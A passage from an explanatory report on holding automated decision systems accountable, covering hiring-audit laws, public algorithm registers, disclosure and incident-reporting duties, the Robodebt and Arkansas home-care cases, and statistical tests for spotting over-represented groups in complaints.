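Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. The auditor must keep the evidence behind each result for ten years. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the data or access, which would make it harder for an auditor who had used random scores to leave that out.

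The auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that the law does not require any organisation to have an audit either. A companion law, SB 813, makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm that an AI model caused. This gives companies some reason to get an audit, and perhaps a stronger reason to want a favourable result.

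CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't "simply grade its own homework". Under the law, someone else does the audit, but the company being audited still chooses the auditor and can keep the results private. New York, by contrast, requires public results but does little to scrutinize auditors. A better law would combine California's register of auditors with New York's duty to publish. The regulator would assign auditors from the register, and employers would pay into a common fund.

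### Audit-washing

Critics of laws like New York's warn of *audit-washing*, in which an organisation uses a weak audit to make a harmful system look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found several claims that fit this description. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to report how many applicants were in each group. A dashboard based only on test data marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

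Claims like these can leave applicants worse off than if there had been no audit. A rejected candidate who reads that an independent expert has cleared the software may not seek advice, and a manager may stop checking the software's recommendations. The law encourages such claims because it requires a calculation but doesn't specify what conclusion an auditor may draw from it.

Even a weak audit law still produces new evidence. Because employers had to publish results, researchers could discover that about 60 audits contained a ratio below 0.8 and that most lacked some demographic data. They could also find the random scores. Their lists gave the city, and later the state Comptroller, companies to examine. If the city had required only a private certificate, both the city and critics would have known about far fewer defects.

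This is a good argument for keeping the law, but so far the evidence is mostly about the quality of audits. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring. To find out, they would need results from a representative group of employers over several years, including what happened to candidates after the software scored them. More audits of the present kind would not provide this information.

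Some of the remedies would take little effort. The city could forbid auditors and vendors to call a tool unbiased based on these ratios, and require them to print the limits for missing data beside each ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers register an audit with the city before they start using a tool. Employers that consider themselves exempt would not register, so the city would also need a short declaration from every employer of a certain size, listing the hiring software it uses and the reason for any exemption it claims. The department could then check a random sample of the declarations, including those from employers that have never published an audit.

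## What must be made public, and does publication change anything?

New York makes employers publish audit results, but it doesn't make them list the hiring software they use. Disclosure rules differ between governments, so an outsider might see a notice that a system is in use, an entry in a public register, the results of an evaluation or a report of a serious incident.

Suppose the Dutch tax office had published a notice, a register entry, an evaluation and an incident report about its childcare benefits model. Parents would have learned from the notice that software helped select applications for checks. A lawyer might have learned from the register entry that citizenship was a risk factor. Only an evaluation would have revealed that the odds ratio for people of foreign descent was 8.39 in 2014. The incident report could have described families who lost their payments despite doing nothing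 wrong, and the office's response.

| Disclosure | What an outsider can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a system is in use, and for what | How it works and how often it is wrong |
| Register entry | Its purpose, data, legal basis and claimed safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
| Published evaluation | Selection or error rates, often by group | Harms the evaluator didn't measure, and later changes |
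| Incident report | What went wrong and what the organisation did next | Failures that nobody noticed |

### The Dutch and British registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems an authority uses, with a description of each. The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022. Each entry has three parts. The first gives general information, including the system's name, owner and status. The second, on responsible use, covers the system's purpose, the reasons for using it, human intervention, risk management, legal basis and impact assessments. The third covers the data, the technical design and any outside supplier.

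The register began as a voluntary scheme, although the government pressed ministries to list the systems that affect people most. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. The register has grown since then, but measuring how complete it is requires counting the missing systems too, as the auditors did.

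The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing algorithmic tools. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and later extended it to some public bodies that deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. Councils and police forces can file records but don't have to. The requirement comes from government policy rather than an Act of Parliament.

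Each British record begins with a short summary for general readers. A longer section names the owner and supplier and describes how the tool fits into a decision, how staff oversee it, how people can appeal, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified. The record also has a field for the model's performance, which a department can fill in without giving error rates for different groups.

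Departments were slow to file. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records were public in January 2025, almost a year after the duty began. Departments have published more since, but it is unclear what share of the relevant systems either country's register covers in late 2026.

### A benefits tool and its register entry

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much outsiders can work out from a register entry, using the case of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide whether residents qualify for welfare. Avola applies rules that its developers based on the legislation and that legal experts checked. It doesn't learn from past cases.

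The researchers interviewed four city employees and drew a preliminary map of the tool and the people responsible for it, based largely on the register entry. They then held two three-hour workshops, one with two of the employees and the other with two people from ombudsman offices and two from civil society organisations. The six participants marked what was missing or unclear, and the researchers merged their maps into one.

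They used this map for a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety. An analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a wrongly refused benefit, then maps who controls each part of the system and what information they get back. The analyst then looks for actions that could be unsafe in bad conditions and works out how each could lead to a loss.

The register entry listed the city's data protection and fundamental rights assessments only as "Yes", with no findings, dates or names of the people consulted. Participants couldn't tell from the entry whether the assessments covered the current version of Avola. They also couldn't tell how the city handled complaints in practice.

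City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but also no error rate. In response to the form's question about error measures, the city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. An outsider who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would still not have learned how often Avola was wrong.

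The city also stated in the entry that Avola only supports caseworkers, who have the final say. De Troya and colleagues call this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". One participant pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or have to write to quality-control staff to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation. They might also trust Avola too much because it seems to simply apply the law. If a government database held an out-of-date address, Avola could apply the rules correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

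This doubt is reasonable because reviewers in experiments often miss errors, but the study doesn't show that Avola's caseworkers miss them too. It had only eight participants, none of them a caseworker using Avola or a resident claiming welfare, and the failures it describes are hypothetical. The city could help settle this by publishing how many recommendations its caseworkers overturned in a year and how many mistakes they caught in a sample of cases with known answers.

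### Australia's new privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million and some smaller ones, such as health providers. According to the legislation quoted in Mondaq's *It's Time To Be More Transparent*, the duty applies when three conditions are met. First, software used by the organisation or on its behalf makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to it. Second, the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Third, the software uses that person's personal information.

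The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, consulted on its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) in May and announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The OAIC interprets the duty broadly. According to *When The Machine Decides* (2026), an account of the guidance by the law firm Piper Alderman, even a spreadsheet formula that ranks clients for aged care counts as a computer program. The duty also covers an employer that lets managers use an AI chat tool to draft the assessments that determine promotions.

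Having a person review the output doesn't by itself exempt an organisation from disclosure. This avoids the loophole that the word "solely" creates in European data protection law. But Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) notes that the guidance makes an exception for machine-learning outputs under extensive human oversight and control. An organisation that prefers not to disclose has a reason to describe its oversight as extensive, and an outsider would find this hard to check.

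The policy must describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. It doesn't have to include results, so a lender could comply by writing that its software uses income and credit history to approve or reject loans, whether the software wrongly rejects 1% of applicants or 30%. Because the policy describes only kinds of decisions, a rejected applicant also can't be sure that software played a part in their own case.

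HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the new rules don't prohibit any automated decision or create a general right to human review. Organisations generally don't have to reveal source code or exactly how an algorithm works. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to state authorities, registered political parties or most small businesses. The OAIC expects organisations to make it easy for people to request more information, but its guidance isn't strictly binding, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). Breaching the disclosure duty itself can lead to civil penalties.

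Freedom of information law already requires Australian agencies to publish information about how they make decisions, but their record is discouraging. In October 2025, the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. One agency stated that it used no AI without human oversight, although other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. Both could be true if the fee calculator isn't AI, which is a good reason for the new duty to cover ordinary software as well.

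The review doesn't show that the other 19 agencies were hiding anything, because an agency can have authority to automate decisions without using it. The OAIC found outside evidence of automation at only two of them. The health department was among the four agencies that disclosed that they automated decisions, but the Ombudsman later criticised its aged-care algorithm, so disclosure evidently did not make the department administer that system well.

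### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occur. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
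- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and normally within 15 days of the developer or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete.

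A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer and the authorities. The developer must then investigate and correct the problem, but must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. It also notifies the European Commission.

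Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish serious incident reports, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what authorities can reveal. A family affected by an incident may therefore never see the developer's account of it. Regulators could still use the reports to spot the same failure in several countries, but journalists and researchers can't check whether they do.

The reporting deadlines suit an event with a clear date, such as a death. Discrimination by a benefits model has no such date and may be visible only in aggregate figures. The 15 days start when the organisation becomes aware of the harm, so an organisation that never calculates error rates for different groups may never have anything to report.

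Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, can have little effect on hiring or benefits systems before December 2027, even though the EU did not postpone the article itself.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The best-known test of whether publication leads to correction concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They named the companies and published the error rates. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

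Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit (2017 tests) | Follow-up (August 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
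| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

This is good evidence that naming the companies helped. General advances in computer vision could explain some of the improvement, but Amazon presumably could use the same advances and still had an error rate of 31.4%. The comparison would be stronger if Raji and Buolamwini had earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so their products may have improved less on other faces.

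The result may not carry over to welfare offices. Anyone could buy access to these products and test them, and customers could choose a competitor, whereas benefit claimants can't take their claims to another government. It is unclear whether anyone has since made a similar before-and-after comparison for a benefits or hiring system.

### Why organisations abandon systems

Sometimes publication leads an organisation to stop using a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, including tools for policing, hiring, health care and benefits. It reconstructs what happened from news articles, court documents and other public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one of the places that used them.

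The researchers divide a typical campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing model for more than a year before residents learned of it from a public report (discovery). Students found through a records request that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing (diagnosis). In other campaigns, critics then spread their findings through the press, protests or social media, and the system's owner argued with them, repaired the system or gave it up. The last phase, death, covers what happens afterwards to the people affected. Campaigns could skip phases or return to earlier ones.

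Publicity often seems to have led owners to abandon a system. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story on the tool. The story had prompted a US senator to question the department about racial bias. Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice. Few publicly explained why, but those that did often cited the harm.

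Access also mattered, because anyone could try a public chatbot and post its bad advice, but outsiders couldn't run an agency's internal tool. Jordan's government refused to reveal which poverty indicators it used to allocate cash assistance, and the system was still running when the study appeared. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop using a system, but this usually took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care.

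The study's figure of 24 out of 40 doesn't measure how often criticism succeeds, because Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns with enough public documentation to reconstruct, which leaves out those that attracted no attention. They also acknowledge that owners may have had undisclosed motives, such as cost.

Abandoning a system doesn't repair the harm it has already done. In most cases where a system had been in use, the owner didn't reconsider its past decisions. Employers, for example, didn't look again at rejected CVs. British exam boards were an exception, because after protests they replaced all the grades an algorithm had produced. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in much the same position received nothing.

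Publishing can also change an organisation before anyone outside reads the result. De Troya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that having to fill in a register could be a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". It prompted authorities to list their algorithms, identify the risks and check that they had safeguards. That is useful, but the Avola entry shows how easily an authority can record that it has done an assessment when the assessment contains no error rate.

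### Gaming, trade secrets and unread reports

One objection to disclosure is that people will use the information to cheat. If a welfare office published the exact points its model gives for each feature, a dishonest applicant could adjust an application to stay below the threshold for being flagged. The office can reasonably withhold those details and still publish how often the model wrongly flags single parents, since that figure doesn't help anyone cheat. Developers can also game a published test by improving their results only on that test, so auditors need to keep some test data secret.

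Companies object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Australia's rules let an organisation leave out commercially confidential information, but only if releasing it could harm the organisation's commercial interests. According to Piper Alderman, the OAIC says that embarrassment or public criticism isn't enough. This distinction is hard to apply to error rates, because a high error rate is both embarrassing and bad for sales. A public authority can avoid the dispute by making publication of the error rates a condition of buying the software.

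The most serious objection is that hardly anyone reads these documents. Rotterdam's auditors concluded in 2024 that it wasn't clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. A participant from an ombudsman's office told de Troya and colleagues that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about how a citizen is affected than about how the system works. The researchers suggest that authorities write for ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations, who can act for the people affected.

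In Oregon, one news story and one senator's questions were enough to end a four-year pilot. But even a diligent journalist can't report a finding unless the authority has measured something first.

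## How do complaints and appeals reveal a harmful system?

Affected people often have evidence of a system's errors before its owner measures them. A woman who receives a demand for money she doesn't owe knows what she earned, and thousands of others may be disputing the same mistake. But someone with the power to act has to connect the cases. In Australia, welfare recipients won hundreds of appeals against an automated debt scheme, yet it ran for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member explained why it was unlawful.

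### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services began the scheme popularly called Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office data gave only annual totals. The department divided a year's income by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

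Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned. She is entitled to the full $600 while out of work. But averaging her $26,000 income over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $100. The department would claim back $500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,500, although she had reported her income correctly and received the right amount.

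Averaging works only for people whose income hardly varies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that data the government already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes. The department also reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to disprove their debts, often with payslips several years old. Some recipients couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

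According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, and that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them.

### Why the rulings did not stop it

Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says that ministers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. The government was criticising its political opponents, but the record of appeals supports its claim.

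A recipient who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor who also wrote the 2026 article, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The department had to prove that a debt existed, and an annual average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

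Other tribunal members mostly agreed. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases that went against averaging and 114 that accepted it, so the department was losing about four in five of these cases. (Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services, gave the first figure as 424 rather than 431.)

Each ruling changed one person's debt and did not bind the department in the next case. The tribunal's first tier also didn't publish its decisions. If the department had appealed to the second tier, the arguments would have become public, and it might have lost there too. Instead, it accepted the individual losses and kept averaging. The Royal Commission found that this "shielded" the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity.

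Some officials saw the risk. The New Daily (2023) also reported that a public servant had warned in an email that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". Yet the manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had never read the key ruling, because her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but they could have searched the decisions for the word "averaging" in an afternoon.

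According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface that it was disheartening that the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the tribunal had not hindered the scheme in any way.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Deanna Amato sue in the Federal Court in 2019 after the government took her tax refund to pay a supposed debt. The government had already cancelled another client's debt before a judge could rule on whether averaging was lawful. In Amato's case it conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court made an order setting out why the debt decision had no proper basis. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that month.

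It then had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million, according to Carney. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in corrupt conduct.

### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials track significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier welfare decisions. It also called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under that framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission separately recommended a body to monitor and audit these systems. In November 2023 the Australian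 Government accepted all the recommendations, in full or in principle.

The framework for regulating federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (ADM) still doesn't exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Pollock (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, that the government had put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it. The department was still consulting in September, according to an article on Kate Chaney MP's website (2026). Chaney introduced her own bill that month, described in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), but the government is unlikely to support it.

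The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials preparing new laws that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself. With this safeguard, Parliament should at least learn of the automation, but authorising software by law doesn't correct errors in its calculations.

Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to fix individual errors but neglect harm to many people at once. He has a personal stake, as a former tribunal member whose rulings the government ignored. But his distinction fits the record, since many of the people who appealed had their debts cancelled.

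### The Arkansas home-care cuts

In Arkansas, lawyers connected the individual cases much sooner. The state pays carers to help disabled and elderly people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm that put each person into a category with a fixed number of hours. Nurses still asked a long list of questions, and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to choose the category.

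Colin Lecher described the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), an investigation for the news site The Verge. Her care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. Nurses couldn't explain the cuts and said the computer had made the decision. Other people with similar cuts called Legal Aid of Arkansas, where the lawyer Kevin De Liban recognised a pattern and went to court.

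The lawsuits gave the lawyers access to information that no beneficiary could have obtained alone. Some people lost dozens of hours of care a month because they scored a three instead of a four on a handful of items. An assessor had recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The software vendor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly too few hours.

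A federal judge ordered the state to send notices that properly explained the reductions. In a separate case, a state judge ruled in May 2018 that officials had adopted the algorithm without the public notice the law required, and barred them from using it until they followed the correct procedure. Procedural rules were enough to stop the algorithm, so neither judge had to decide whether it allocated care fairly. This helps claimants because a missing notice is much easier to prove than a flawed formula.

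### The rights that a complaint depends on

People can't contest a decision they don't know about, or identify a software error without knowing that software was involved. Each decision should therefore come with a notice that software was used. A general statement in a privacy policy, which Australia will require from December 2026, is a poor substitute.

The notice also has to explain enough for the person to spot the mistake. For the woman in the Robodebt example, the sentence "We divided your annual income by 26" would have been enough, and more helpful than a long account of data matching.

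Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Like the Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports, this right will probably have little effect before December 2027. Even then, it may not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because dividing annual income by 26 is too simple to count as artificial intelligence.

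Data protection law covers some of these cases. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that people subject to a solely automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. Giving them a complicated formula without explaining it is not enough.

The person also needs a reviewer who can question the method. A Robodebt reviewer who only repeated the division would have confirmed the false debt, as some of Michigan's investigators did with averaged wages. The review must also come before the harm becomes irreversible. The Royal Commission recommended that the department generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. Otherwise someone with little money may have to pay before the dispute is settled.

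Finally, most people need help to challenge a decision. Amato and the Arkansas beneficiaries had free lawyers, who also saw enough clients to notice that the same thing was happening to many of them. The commission acknowledged this work but recommended only that the government "have regard" to its importance when considering funding, which doesn't require any spending.

### Turning reports into evidence about a system

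Complaints are of little use for evaluating a system if officials answer each one and file it away. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first published June 2025) proposes collecting reports to evaluate the system itself. Anyone affected by the system could report a bad experience. An administrator would decide in advance what pattern would require action, and combine the reports over time. For example, a bank's loan applicants might report refusals they considered unfair, and an excess of reports from one group would start an investigation.

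Dai and colleagues contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about financial companies to those companies, which must respond. Officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several this way. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in the financial complaints. This may understate the complaints' effect, since the bureau says it uses them to guide its supervision of companies. Academics have found patterns in the same data, so the complaints contain enough information to reveal them.

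If the organisation that runs the system also administers the reporting scheme, it can correct the system quickly, but it can also hide the findings. An outside group can publish them and go to court, but it has less information and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay. They know of no public reporting scheme of the kind they propose in mainstream use for an AI system.

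In the Robodebt case, the department had the rulings in its own files and could have counted them at any time. This is a reason to prefer an outside administrator, or at least to publish the totals.

### A test for over-represented groups

If single parents file many of the complaints about a benefits system, it could be because the system harms them more often or simply because there are many of them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, present a test that takes the size of the group into account. Let *m* be the group's share of everyone the system decides about, and *r* its share of the reports. The administrator chooses a factor *β* above 1 and tests whether:

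r > β × m

A group can also be over-represented because its members complain more readily. The researchers therefore assume a limit, *b*, on how many reports the group files per case of harm compared with the average. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, then satisfies:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

A group's reporting rate equals its rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports it files per case of harm. If single parents are 10% of claimants but file 20% of the reports, they report at twice the average rate. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as other people on average, their rate of harm must be at least 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, times the average.

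Because reports arrive one at a time, the researchers use sequential tests, including a version of the betting test for monitoring. The imaginary sceptic now bets that the next report will come from the group:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (a − β × m)]

Here *a* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With a *β* of 1.5 and a *λ* of 0.5, each report from a single parent raises her wealth by 42.5%, and every other report lowers it by 7.5%. If single parents file 20% of the reports, her wealth will reach 20 times its starting value after roughly 350 reports, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. An administrator who tests many groups has to set a higher threshold. For 29 groups and a 10% risk of any false alarm, the threshold is 290 times the starting wealth (29 ÷ 0.1).

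Dai and colleagues ran the betting test retrospectively on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. With a *β* of 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the most affected. But the researchers already knew which side effect to examine, while an administrator at the time would have had to pick it out from many others.

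They also tested the method on American mortgage decisions from 2019, where they had to simulate the complaints. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried different assumptions about who complains. With a *β* of 1.2, the betting test gave these averages:

| Who complains after a refusal | Reports before the first alarm | Relative risk of the flagged group |
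|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

The test found groups that actually suffered more of these refusals, even when most complaints came from people with weaker applications. Raising *β* to 1.8 made it far slower, at about 16,400 reports in the first case. A faster but less rigorous test sometimes did badly. When *β* was 1.6 and most complaints came from applicants with poor finances, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A high relative risk gives an investigator a good reason to examine the files, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because lenders consider more than the ratio of debt to income.

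### The people who don't complain

The test's main weakness is that some harmed groups may complain less than others. Suppose single parents suffer wrongful debts at twice the average rate but are half as likely to report each one. They would file exactly their share of the reports, and the test would miss the harm. Dai and colleagues can allow for a group that complains too readily by raising *β*, but no one can tell from complaints alone how much a group has left unreported.

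The people a system harms most may well be among the least likely to complain or appeal. They may not know that software made the decision, or may assume that the government's figure is right. Someone who is ill, has moved house or can't read the letter may miss the deadline for an appeal. Others may fear that a complaint will affect their next payment. In the Robodebt case, the Royal Commission counted 545 tribunal rulings, about one for every 1,460 debts. An official who judged error by the number of appeals would have concluded that the scheme worked almost perfectly. The small numbers of review requests over Australia's aged-care tool and of complaints under New York's hiring law are also poor evidence that those systems do little harm.

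Comparing demographic groups can also miss an error that affects all of them. Averaging people's income harmed those with irregular earnings, who could be of any age, sex or ethnicity. A comparison of groups might have found nothing, but someone who read 50 of the complaints would probably have noticed that they described the same calculation.

An authority has to look for harm among people who don't complain. It could draw a random sample of unchallenged decisions and check each against the original evidence. Even a few hundred files would have exposed the harm Robodebt was causing. Michigan eventually checked all its unappealed fraud findings in this way.

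### What software can do with complaints

Software could do much of the work that the Australian appeals branch said was impossible. It can sort complaints by subject, group those that describe the same problem in different words, and count how often the tribunal rejects a particular method. It can run the test for over-represented groups after every new report. A language model could also help people write complaints, which might encourage some who now stay silent to file one.

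False reports can also fool software. Dai and colleagues warn that people may submit them to manipulate the result, much as they flood websites with fake reviews. Software can flag a hundred identical complaints, but these could come from one dishonest person or from a hundred people who copied an advice centre's template, and someone has to contact the complainants to find out which.

To decide whether to believe a claimant who has lost her payslips, someone has to listen to her account and judge what other evidence it would be fair to expect. Compensation requires someone with the authority to decide what a person should receive for a lost home or months of distress, and to pay it. An investigator may also need to ask an employer for old wage records. Before Robodebt, the department's staff often requested these records themselves, and the scheme was supposed to save money partly by leaving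 that work to the people accused of owing money.

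## What do affected people add to an evaluation?

Affected people can help evaluate a whole system, sometimes before it makes any decisions, whereas a complaint usually concerns one decision and arrives after someone has been harmed. They may notice harms that experts overlook. But most recent studies of their contribution have examined chatbots or imagined cases rather than working systems that decide about benefits or jobs. Few organisations also have to act on what participants find.

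### From being informed to stopping a system

Organisations use the word "participation" for anything from notifying people to giving them a veto. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) distinguishes symbolic inclusion from shared power, and defines participation as influence that can be linked to a change in a system or its governance. By that definition, the first row of this table doesn't count as participation, and the second often doesn't either.

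| Form | What people can do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn that a system is in use | Time to read and understand a notice |
| Being consulted | Give opinions that the organisation may ignore | Hours of surveys or meetings, and sometimes retelling a painful experience |
| Choosing what is tested | Decide which harms, groups or errors an evaluator examines | Several sessions, and learning how the system works |
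| Running the test | Collect and interpret the evidence | Half an hour to several weeks, and some loss of privacy |
| Being able to stop the system | Refuse it or suspend it | A continuing commitment, and responsibility for the result |

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about the city's welfare model, but the council could not stop it. Even a large consultation can leave its organisers in charge. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how to prevent harms from generative AI in the news media. Participants read stories written by GPT-4 and proposed remedies, which a second group ranked.

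The researchers chose the ten harms by taking the ten that earlier participants had rated highest and replacing three with harms that an expert on the team thought were more open to policy intervention. They also reduced about 480 suggestions to 228 by merging similar ones and removing those that weren't matters for policy. A language model then condensed the results into one-page summaries for policymakers, who are free to ignore them. Barnett and colleagues say they want to inform policymakers rather than replace them.

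German employees have much more power. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the employees' elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor their conduct or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Council members do this work in paid time, and the employer pays for an expert when they have to assess an AI system. The right covers only employees, not benefit claimants.

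### An end-user audit, step by step

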